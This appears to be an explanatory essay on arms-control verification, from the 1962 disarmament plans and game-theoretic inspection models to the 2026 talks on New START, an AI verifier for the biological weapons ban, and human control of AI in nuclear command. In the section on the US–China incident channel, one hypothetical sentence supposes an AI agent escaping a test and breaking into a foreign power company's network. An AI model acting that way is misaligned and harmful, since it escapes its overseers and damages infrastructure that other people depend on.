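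The Soviet and American plans conflicted over nuclear weapons. The first stage of the Soviet plan would have removed the missiles, bombers and overseas bases that NATO relied on to offset Soviet conventional strength in Europe. The first stage of the American plan would have cut everyone's weapons by the same percentage, preserving a large American lead in long-range nuclear weapons. Both governments had promised that no stage would give anyone an advantage, but they had never agreed how to measure one. In the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, Bulgaria argued that only the Soviet draft would remove the nuclear danger in the first stage. The Soviet Union made a partial concession in September 1962, when it offered to let both superpowers keep a few intercontinental missiles until the end of the second stage. It later extended the offer to the end of the third.

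The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about what inspectors could count. The United States wanted them to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. The Soviet Union accepted inspection of the destruction but regarded counting the remaining weapons as espionage, and McCloy had to omit a sentence about this from the joint principles. Finkelstein summed up the dispute with the heading "Inspection of Disarmament or of Armaments?" in a study of inspection from the period.

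Suppose country A declares 1,000 launchers but has 1,200. It scraps 300 in front of inspectors, who report a perfect first stage, but it still has 900 when it should have 700. Inspectors could detect this only by counting the remaining launchers, which would also reveal their locations to A's rival, country B, at a time when A has fewer to lose.

Even without these quarrels, the American plan might have stalled after three years. Its second stage could not begin until every militarily significant state had joined. Communist China, which was not at the Geneva talks or in the United Nations, could have blocked that stage by staying out.

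### Letting the rival choose where to look

Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, suggested a way to inspect a country's remaining arms without exposing them all at once. Under his plan, as The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control* reported in 1961, each country would spread its arms over ten territories. Its rival would pick one, and that territory would disarm completely under full inspection. Inspection would then grow in step with disarmament, as the Soviet Union said it wanted.

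The American outline included a version of this as an example. Each country would declare the total number of weapons in each zone but keep their exact locations secret. After the other side chose a zone, the country would reveal the locations there and let inspectors in by air and on the ground. Each zone would stay open as inspectors moved on to others, so that the whole country would be open by the end of the third stage.

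A country has to commit to its totals before it knows which zones the inspectors will visit, so any false total risks being exposed. Suppose there are ten zones, the rival opens three at random in the first stage, and inspectors find everything in a zone they enter. If a country hides weapons in one zone, the inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding some. The chance rises to 53 per cent if it uses two zones and 92 per cent if it uses five. Sampling is therefore good for detecting widespread cheating but much worse for detecting a single secret depot.

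A government could also move weapons out of a zone as soon as its rival chose it for inspection. The U.S. State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group*, from the summer of 1962, examined this problem. It found that watching transport would take far more inspectors than anything else, and that guarding every zone boundary in a country was impractical. It proposed sealing only the chosen zone by banning outgoing traffic for a few hours while inspectors arrived. It also warned that countries might gerrymander their zones.

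The panel thought that American intelligence could probably check declarations of bombers, fixed launch sites and missile submarines without inspectors. It was much less confident about mobile launchers and the missiles themselves, so it recommended that inspectors count launch sites too. Ten years later, the SALT I negotiators limited launchers for the same reason.

Zonal inspection was never properly considered. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1962) records that Britain had told the Geneva conference that sampling held considerable promise, and that Rusk had offered detailed plans. By April the Soviet delegation had shown no interest. The scheme was attached to a treaty that nobody signed, so its weaknesses were never tested in practice.

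### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the American and Soviet governments were arguing over a much smaller step, a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Washington had already come down from between ten and twenty, according to Science for Peace (1984). In August the two governments signed a treaty that left underground tests legal.

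Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about procedures. Mathematics can at least show how much the difference between three and seven might have mattered, and Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, had begun to work this out. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), he considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors under a test ban.

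The smallest interesting case has two periods, one inspection and one possible violation. The violator gets +1 for a violation that escapes inspection, −1 for one the inspector catches, and 0 for complying. The inspector gets the opposite. Both choose what to do in the first period, and the violator then sees whether the inspector has used the inspection.

| Violator's payoff | Violate in period 1 | Wait |
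|---|---|---|
| Inspect in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Save the inspection | +1 | 0 |

If the violator waits and the inspector has already used the inspection, the violator can safely violate in the second period and get +1. If the inspector still has the inspection, the violator does best to comply and get 0.

Let p be the chance that the inspector checks the first period. Violating at once is worth −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p to the violator, and waiting is worth p. The inspector wants to minimize the larger of these two values, which happens when they are equal. Setting 1 − 2p = p gives p = 1/3, and the game is worth 1/3 to the violator.

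The violator's best plan is also to violate at once with probability 1/3. When both sides follow their best plans, the chance of an undetected violation is 4/9, of compliance 4/9, and of a caught violation 1/9. An inspector who tossed a fair coin would do worse, because a violator who always waited would then get an average payoff of 1/2. Saving an inspection is useful because it continues to deter violations until the inspector uses it.

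The same reasoning, working back from the last period, covers n periods and m inspections. The value to the violator is

V = C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, m)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose ten tremors a year look suspicious and any one of them could hide a test. With three inspections the game is worth 0.48 to the violator, and with seven it is worth only 0.04. With twenty suspicious tremors the values are 0.72 and 0.37.

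By this measure the gap between three and seven inspections was large, but better seismographs could have made up for much of it. If they had cut the suspicious tremors from ten to five, three inspections would have lowered the value to 0.15. Three American and three Soviet scientists had proposed something like this in September 1962, at one of the unofficial Pugwash conferences. The Federation of American Scientists described their plan as a large system of automatic recording stations that would supply the international control commission with seismic data.

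The numbers depend on the assumption that being caught is exactly as bad for the violator as success is good. If the penalty for being caught is 9 instead of 1, the two-period game is worth only 1/11 to the violator. Its value always stays above zero, because a violator who has seen the inspector use the last inspection can cheat without risk. If the violator could not see whether the inspection had been used, the inspector could choose either period with equal probability, and the violator would gain nothing on average by cheating. A program that searches satellite images can keep its inspections hidden, unlike inspectors who arrive by aeroplane.

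Dresher's payoffs also treat a caught violation as a win for the inspector, but most governments would prefer no violation. In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that an inspector with this preference can do better by announcing in advance the odds that it will inspect, provided it sticks to them.

### What a move gives away

By then Maschler was part of a larger project for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Sorin tells the story in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, a review of the book that published the results in 1995. Between 1966 and 1968, the Princeton company Mathematica gave the agency a series of reports by Robert Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns. They studied repeated games with incomplete information, in which the same players play each other repeatedly but at least one does not know exactly which game they are playing. Arms talks are like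 this because neither side knows the other's real strength.

Suppose A's best forces are in either the north or the south. A knows which, but B thinks the two are equally likely. In each period, A presses one region and B guards one. A gains 1 if it presses the region where it is strong while B guards the other, and 0 otherwise.

If A always presses where it is strong, it may win the first round, but B learns the secret and guards that region from then on. If A tosses a coin each time, it presses in the right place half the time and finds it unguarded half of those times, for an average of 1/4. A player who didn't know the secret could do just as well. A's information is therefore worthless in the long run, because B learns it when A uses it.

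This is not always so. Aumann's *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament* (2025), a reprint of the first report, also describes cases where a player should disclose what it knows, and others where it should disclose only part. In a standard example of partial disclosure, A knows whether it is strong or weak, and B again thinks the two equally likely. The table gives A's payoff.

| | B presses | B guards | B waits |
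|---|---|---|---|
| A is strong and moves boldly | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A is strong and moves cautiously | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| A is weak and moves boldly | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| A is weak and moves cautiously | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A averages 0 if it reveals nothing, because B waits, and also if it reveals everything, because B guards against a strong A and presses a weak one. Suppose instead that A makes its first move bold with probability 3/4 if it is strong and 1/4 if it is weak, then repeats that move forever. When B sees a bold move, it concludes that A is strong with probability 3/4. A then averages 3 if B presses, 1 if B guards, and 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 if B waits. So A averages at least 1 whatever B does, and the same is true after a cautious move.

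Aumann and Maschler proved a general rule for games in which one side, A, has all the information. Let p be B's initial belief and u(p) what A can get without revealing anything. A's long-run payoff is the value at p of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. In a game of n periods, A can exceed this payoff by at most C/√n, where C is a constant, so A's gain from surprise shrinks as the game gets longer. When both sides have secrets, as is usual in disarmament, a game that goes on forever may have no single value.

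These results assume that each side draws every correct inference from the other's moves. Human analysts miss many of these inferences. A program that tracked every deployment and updated the odds would miss fewer, so each side's secrets should lose their value sooner.

The last report dealt with games in which both sides can gain. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns showed that cooperation that is possible and better for both sides sometimes cannot occur in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own plan. As an illustration, suppose each side gains 3 from mutual cuts, but B may have a secret stockpile. If it does, it will exploit the cuts and A will lose 10. A should agree only if the chance of a stockpile is below 3/13, or about 23 per cent. At 30 per cent there is no deal, even if B has no stockpile and both would have gained. B can't solve this by promising that it has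 no stockpile, because it would make the same promise if it had one.

The three mathematicians also found methods that make more agreements possible. One lets rivals toss a fair coin without a referee. Each secretly writes down 0 or 1, and they reveal the numbers together. They choose one option if the numbers match and the other if they differ. As long as one side chooses its number at random, the other cannot affect the odds. Two governments could use this to choose a zone to inspect.

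The reports became famous among game theorists, who quoted them for decades although copies were very hard to find. They seem to have had much less effect on negotiations. They explain when secrets should leak and trust should fail, but to apply them a diplomat would need to know the very payoffs and probabilities that the two sides were hiding.

### Starting with small steps

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States try to show its honesty through actions rather than words. It would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule whether or not Moscow had promised anything, and invite a response. The next step could be larger if the Soviet Union reciprocated, but if it took advantage, the United States would resist firmly and then try again. The United States would keep its nuclear deterrent throughout, so no single step could put it in serious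 danger. Osgood called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

No government adopted Osgood's full programme. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and the test-ban treaty followed within two months. The effect of his announcement is hard to judge because the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier. Osgood's method works best with visible actions, and a rival might reasonably wonder whether a country was giving up something it no longer needed.

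Thomas Schelling had already given a more calculating reason for small steps. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) quotes his suggestion that rivals divide one big bargain into consecutive parts. Suppose two countries have 100 launchers each, and scrapping one lowers its owner's payoff by 1 and raises the rival's by 2. If they scrap everything at once, a country that cheats avoids a loss of 100 and can't be punished in a later round. If they scrap ten at a time, a country that cheats in the first round avoids a loss of 10 but loses a net gain of 10 in each of the nine later rounds.

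In the tenth and last round, a side that cheats keeps 10 launchers and loses nothing. If both sides foresee this, they have no future gains to protect in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cutting a tenth of the remaining launchers each time avoids the problem because there is no last round. Cheating always saves a tenth of the remaining stock but risks future gains worth up to nine times as much. The drawback is that the number of launchers never quite reaches zero. The plans of 1962 had fixed deadlines for complete disarmament, so they also had a last round.

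Economists took more than forty years to work out Schelling's idea formally. They found that small steps can support much more cooperation than one big step, but full cooperation needs strong assumptions, such as players who care about the distant future as much as the present.

### Rules in place of bargaining

Equal percentage cuts are the simplest rule, but they don't reduce some dangers. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* objected to a Soviet proposal from the early 1980s to cut launchers by 25 per cent, because it would leave both sides' forces as vulnerable as before. If each side has 1,000 silo-based missiles with five warheads each, it can aim five warheads at each enemy silo. After the cut, each side has 750 missiles and 3,750 warheads, which is still five per enemy silo.

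Stephen Salter, an engineer at the University of Edinburgh, wanted a rule that would remove the most threatening weapons first. *New Proposal Would Cut Through Arms Asymmetries* (Spencer, 1985) describes his method, which works like having one child cut the cake and the other choose. Each side lists its nuclear weapons and divides 100 per cent of its arsenal's military value among them. Each then picks weapons from the other's list for destruction, up to a limit of perhaps 1 per cent of the declared value. Both sides then revalue their remaining weapons and repeat the process.

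Suppose A has 100 missiles in silos and 100 on submarines. It values each silo missile at 0.25 per cent of its arsenal and each submarine missile at 0.75 per cent, because the submarines would survive an attack. B reverses these values when it judges the threat, because the silo missiles are accurate enough for a first strike. B uses its 1 per cent cut to remove four silo missiles, which eliminates 3 per cent of the threat it perceives. If A views B's arsenal the same way, each side believes it has given up 1 per cent of its own arsenal's value and removed 3 per cent of the threat from the other.

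Under Salter's rule, the sides don't have to agree on what the cuts are for, as they would with a scheduling program. Each side pursues its own aims, and the dangerous weapons still tend to be cut first.

If A knows what B fears, it can manipulate the rule to some extent by declaring each silo missile to be worth 0.74 per cent and each submarine missile 0.26. B still prefers silo missiles but can now choose only one or two of them. It removes about 1 per cent of the threat, while A loses only about a third of 1 per cent by its own private values. B can always remove at least 1 per cent, because both sets of shares add up to 100, but A has taken most of the bonus. Software that could work out a rival's fears would make this easier.

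Spencer thought that verification was "fairly easy" and that comparing unlike weapons was the real obstacle. That view of verification seems too optimistic, because one side cannot choose a weapon that the other has left off its list. No negotiators had tried the rule by 1985, and Spencer did not expect them to until the public demanded a breakthrough.

In a more recent proposal, described in Prospect's *Fifty Nobel laureates* (2021), the laureates asked all members of the United Nations to cut their military spending by 2 per cent a year for five years. Half of the savings would go to a global fund under United Nations supervision, according to the text published by the InterAcademy Partnership. The laureates argued that if rivals cut spending together, they would preserve deterrence and become less hostile.

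Five such cuts would leave spending 9.6 per cent lower. Starting from $2 trillion, the world would save about $580 billion over the five years compared with level spending. The laureates' "peace dividend" of up to $1 trillion by 2030 would therefore require governments to keep spending down afterwards, or to have otherwise been planning increases. A cap on budgets also doesn't reduce existing weapons, which favours countries that already have large stocks, and much military spending is secret. World military spending has kept rising despite the laureates' request.

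### The KGB's computer

These schemes mostly assume that better information and calculation will make rivals safer. A Soviet program from the early 1980s is a reason to be careful about this assumption.

In 1981, according to a CIA study (1997), Soviet intelligence services went on alert for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack" (War on the Rocks, 2021), or VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise". Its method resembled one that the American inspection panel had recommended in 1962 for catching treaty violations. Analysts compare reports with a list of indicators, each of which may mean little alone, and look for a pattern.

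The KGB also had a special unit to run a computer model that measured the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review declassified in 2015, the model was meant to give warning when the Soviet Union had become so weak that it might be justified in striking first. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the review's description of a database with more than 40,000 weighted elements, on which Soviet leaders were "highly dependent".

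In late 1983 NATO began to deploy the Pershing II missile in West Germany. Its range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from there, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500, and the Soviets calculated that the deployment cut Moscow's warning of a first strike to about eight minutes. A program given the wrong range could raise a false alarm even if all its calculations were correct.

The reports from abroad were also unreliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that he and his colleagues reported alarming signs they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. In Moscow these reports would have looked like confirmation. A modern AI might well have corrected the missile's range, but its assessment would still have depended on how much weight it gave the spies' reports.

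In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The advisory board concluded that the Soviet fear was real and that the United States might unknowingly have put relations "on a hair trigger". The CIA study also found the fear largely genuine. Miles (2020) disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, finding that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly.

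Miles's evidence makes it hard to argue that the program nearly started a war. It is still alarming that Soviet officials set out to build a system for determining when to consider striking first. It is less clear whether the model's results frightened them or only quantified a fear they already had.

The board was just as critical of American analysts, who had declared in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. It wanted them to put numbers on how likely each possible explanation was and how much harm would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that Soviet leaders genuinely feared war, that dismissing a genuine fear would do 100 units of harm, and that taking a false one seriously would do 5. The expected harm is 20 units from dismissing the fear and only 4 from taking it seriously, so taking it seriously is the better choice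 even though the fear is probably false. Monitoring software could report both numbers for each explanation, whereas a single verdict of "compliant" or "violating" would leave out the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting one.

During Able Archer, the officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of the Soviet alert and did nothing. The board thought they were right but had relied on instinct rather than guidance. A program set to match every alert would have raised the tension.

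### How much verification did states accept?

Wan and colleagues counted how many agreements had no oversight, using a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) used the same database to test whether more dangerous weapons get stricter inspection. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on matters such as how far inspectors can go and whether a state can refuse them. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. START I scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, scored 19, while the Open Skies treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights, scored 36.

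Both studies came out of a two-day research event, and the second team chose its own weights, so small differences between scores mean little. But the gap between START I and the Biological Weapons Convention is too large to dismiss. The team attributes it to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict inspection and had equal reason to want it, while agreements among many countries end up with weaker verification even when the weapons are just as dangerous. The three highest-scoring treaties were all between Washington and Moscow and covered particular kinds of nuclear weapon, whereas the plans of 1962 would have put every weapon in every country under one inspectorate.

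## What have governments recently proposed and agreed?

The last arms treaty between the United States and Russia that provided for close inspections expired on 5 February 2026. Since then, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents have promised to talk about nuclear risks, and Britain has asked the world's largest economies to keep AI under human control. The American government is also supposed to be building an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. None of these steps has yet reduced any country's forces.

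### How New START worked and why it ended

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. Warheads in storage did not count. Each bomber counted as one warhead because neither country keeps its bombers loaded in peacetime, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

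The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year, gave each missile and bomber an identifying number, and told each other when these moved. Each side could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors waited until they had landed to name the base they wanted to see, and the host then had an hour to stop missiles and bombers from leaving it. The American inspection panel of 1962 had recommended a similar ban on outgoing traffic. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning how they were built.

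Ten of the 18 inspections could include a check like this. Suppose a country had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and its rival used all ten checks on missiles chosen at random. Each check would have a 10 per cent chance of exposing the cheating, and the ten together would have about a 65 per cent chance. After two years of such checks, the chance would be 88 per cent. Satellites can't replace these checks because they can photograph a silo but not the warheads on the missile inside.

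Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data but promised to keep to the numerical limits, and the United States then withheld its own data. The State Department later reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but it could not be sure without inspectors.

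In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. This would have kept the limits but not the inspections. Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that included China.

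Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, explained the official view to senators in March 2026. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026), he pointed out that New START allowed only one extension, which the Biden administration had used in 2021. But Putin's offer did not depend on an extension, since two governments can observe a limit without a treaty. DiNanno's stronger objections were that New START did not cover China or Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, in which the United States was at a serious disadvantage.

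He also argued that the treaty had enabled China's rapid nuclear build-up by holding the other two powers back. China's arsenal did grow quickly during those years, but the timing alone does not show that the treaty caused this. Limits on American and Russian forces also gave China less to fear and less to catch up with. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says China's motives are still uncertain. It lists the war in Ukraine and worries about China as the main obstacles to extending New START, and doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers.

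Wider negotiations on nuclear weapons went no better. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers have promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members review the treaty about every five years. The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

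### Three presidents in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, during a summit of Pacific economies, the first meeting of its kind. Their short declaration repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. The three presidents also committed to strategic stability and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

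The declaration contains no limits on arsenals and no steps towards any, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. Its other main points concern reform of the United Nations, oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court. It is weaker on disarmament than a statement the same three countries made with Britain and France in January 2022, which named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the new promise useful but "woefully insufficient". He wanted all five countries to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow negotiated a successor to New START.

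China has traditionally refused to discuss arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in his statement for the meeting, though he did repeat that nuclear weapons should eventually be banned and destroyed.

China may not have dropped its demand for deep American cuts, however. Trump told Fox News that same morning that the Chinese were willing to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. New START had allowed only 1,550 deployed warheads, so the United States would also have had to scrap some weapons in storage. Trump added that "you only need about ten", but said such deep cuts would be hard for him to make. If his account is accurate, China perhaps wanted the cuts as part of a bargain instead of as a condition for talks.

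The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, played down the declaration. According to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), he saw no grounds for saying that Russia would begin a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well, though he said the meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer. He also thought it would be rash to reduce stability to a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons were appearing. Ryabkov did not contradict the declaration, which never described the dialogue as formal, but the three countries seem unlikely to agree on numbers without formal talks.

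Officials from the five recognised nuclear powers have met informally and occasionally since 2010, most recently in New York in October 2026, and none of their governments has described what they discussed. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the United States and China have also been talking quietly about an American allegation that China carried out a nuclear explosion equivalent to about 10 tons of TNT in June 2020. The Hiroshima bomb was roughly 1,500 times as powerful.

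CNN reported in October that China had proposed letting each side visit the other's weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it. Two days after the report, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, told a meeting at the United Nations that the monitoring system for the test-ban treaty could not verify a complete ban. His claim fits Coe and Vaynman's point that a limit of zero needs more monitoring than a higher one.

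### An AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons

The clearest proposal to use AI for arms control came from President Trump. On 23 September 2025, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans its members, which include almost every country, from developing, producing or keeping these weapons. It has no inspectors and no formal way to verify compliance. Members send each other voluntary reports, called confidence-building measures, on relevant activities. In the 1990s they began negotiating a legally binding verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States refused to support the draft.

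Verification is difficult because the convention bans purposes more than objects. Under the general purpose criterion, a member may keep germs or equipment only for peaceful reasons, and only in types and quantities that fit those reasons. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine could also grow them for a weapon, so an inspector who finds one must still work out its purpose. The same difficulty keeps drones and cyber weapons almost free of treaties. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible.

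Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. He did not say what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious. Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, looked for a document with these details and reports in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) that neither the White House nor the State Department had published one.

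Russia called the idea "brilliant". Specialists were more cautious, though several saw uses for AI. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggested searching genetic data for signs of unusual engineering. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, prepared for a UN committee, wrote that AI could find patterns in research and production and help analyse public information, but argued that it could only supplement declarations, consultations between governments and, when necessary, site visits. Lentzos also wanted governments to decide what verification was for before they designed tools to do it.

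Fluegel agreed that AI would not fill the gap by itself, but thought the experts were missing a political opportunity. The United States had been lukewarm about verification for decades, and now its president had publicly asked for it. Fluegel suggested keeping the president interested with smaller projects that would also export American technology, such as AI tools to help poorer countries prepare their reports. This advice was reasonable, but following it could produce useful software without bringing verification any closer.

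In December 2025, the United States held a lunchtime event during the convention's annual meeting in Geneva. The flyer for *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025) listed implementation, verification and enforcement as topics, along with the question "What exactly is AI?" According to Zanders, DiNanno listed several uses for AI, such as filling in the reports, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but didn't connect it to AI. When a campaigner asked how anyone would ensure that an AI verifier worked, the speakers avoided the question. The American delegation submitted no working paper.

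In March 2026 DiNanno told the Senate that his department was trying to make the system a reality in "the very near term". The negotiations in Geneva were moving slowly towards something less ambitious. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports a clear consensus in February that the convention's next review conference, in 2027, should set up a group to study compliance and verification. The United States proposed that this group look only at the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many other delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promise to share peaceful technology. A verification system would have less to check under the American proposal, and so might be easier to build.

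In August, the United States also raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the section on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The detailed daily accounts of that session record no American proposal for an AI system.

If countries have no legal obligation to hand over laboratory records, such a system has to rely on public information, voluntary reports and whatever its owner's intelligence agencies collect. The United States could build that without anyone's permission, as part of its national technical means. But other countries would then have to take America's word for the results, so it would not be a system "that everyone can trust". A shared system would need shared data, and probably a treaty requiring countries to supply it.

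Russia and Iran raised objections in recent sessions of the wider talks, and Russia blocked the agenda of the December 2025 meeting despite praising Trump's idea, so the United States is not the main obstacle. By the end of August, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text. The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned in August that the whole process could implode without an agreement.

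The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) did not list biological weapons among the major issues when Trump addressed the General Assembly again in September 2026. More than a year after the promise, the American government does not appear to have published a design, a budget or a test of the system.

### Keeping AI away from the launch decision

Governments have made more progress on limiting AI than on using it to limit other weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement was a single sentence in a record of their meeting and included no way to verify compliance.

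The sentence also allows AI to warn of an attack, recommend targets or estimate how much time is left, because it rules out only a machine that launches missiles on its own. It would have allowed the KGB's computer model of the 1980s, since Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to act on the model's results. A better agreement might have to specify which tasks software may perform before the decision, and compliance would be much harder to verify.

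Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that Russia had joined such discussions. The Post's sources said that officials from the three countries were working on guardrails for AI in nuclear command, and had chosen the subject partly because they might agree on it, after the war in Ukraine and North Korea's weapons had largely dropped off the agenda.

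The main points of the three presidents' declaration include no such commitment. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two leaders did agree in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side explained how this would work. Perry World House observes that governments readily reject the idea of an AI that launches nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing such a system.

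The United States and China have also agreed to talk about AI more generally. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they decided to set up a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "Super Intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, the US government could use the channel to explain that this was an accident, not the start of an attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a government planning an attack might send the same message.

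Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. The arrangements are not arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI and have no verification or enforcement. Even this modest cooperation looked uncertain about a week after the visit, when Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

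Perry World House is more hopeful about this area than about traditional arms control. Technology changes quickly and governments want to keep their options open, but the centre argues that an agreement made now would not become obsolete within months, because armed forces take years to absorb new software. This is plausible for nuclear command, where commanders have strong reasons to be cautious, but it may be too optimistic elsewhere, as armies at war have adopted AI much faster.

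### The Manchester Compact

In September 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global deal on AI. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. By 30 November the plan was called the Manchester Compact. It would call for people to be able to intervene in what advanced AI does, for countries to report incidents, and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

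The G20 works by consensus, so the compact would need American support, and the United States has repeatedly opposed central international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected such control at the UN Security Council in September 2025. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, introduced a declaration urging governments to treat AI as an opportunity before considering restrictions. China does not oppose international oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

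Burnham's plan may survive this opposition if it remains a set of principles that each country applies for itself. The US government would find an independent body with power over American companies much less acceptable. The American position is also hard to reconcile with Trump's biological weapons proposal. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had said he hoped the United Nations could help with an AI verification system. For other countries to trust that system, an international body will probably need the authority to examine and test it.

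### Has any government proposed that AI manage the cuts?

Most of these initiatives treat AI as something to control. Only one would use AI to control other weapons.

| Initiative | What governments have done | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| New START | Let it expire in February 2026 | None |
| Shenzhen declaration | Promised a dialogue on nuclear risks | None in its main points |
| AI system for the Biological Weapons Convention | The United States promised it in 2025 but has not published a design | Tool of arms control |
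| US–China statement of 2024 | Agreed on human control over nuclear use | Object of control |
| Three-way exchanges on nuclear command | Reportedly discussed guardrails | Object of control |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed to set them up | Object of confidence-building |
| Manchester Compact | Britain proposed it for 2027 | Object of control |

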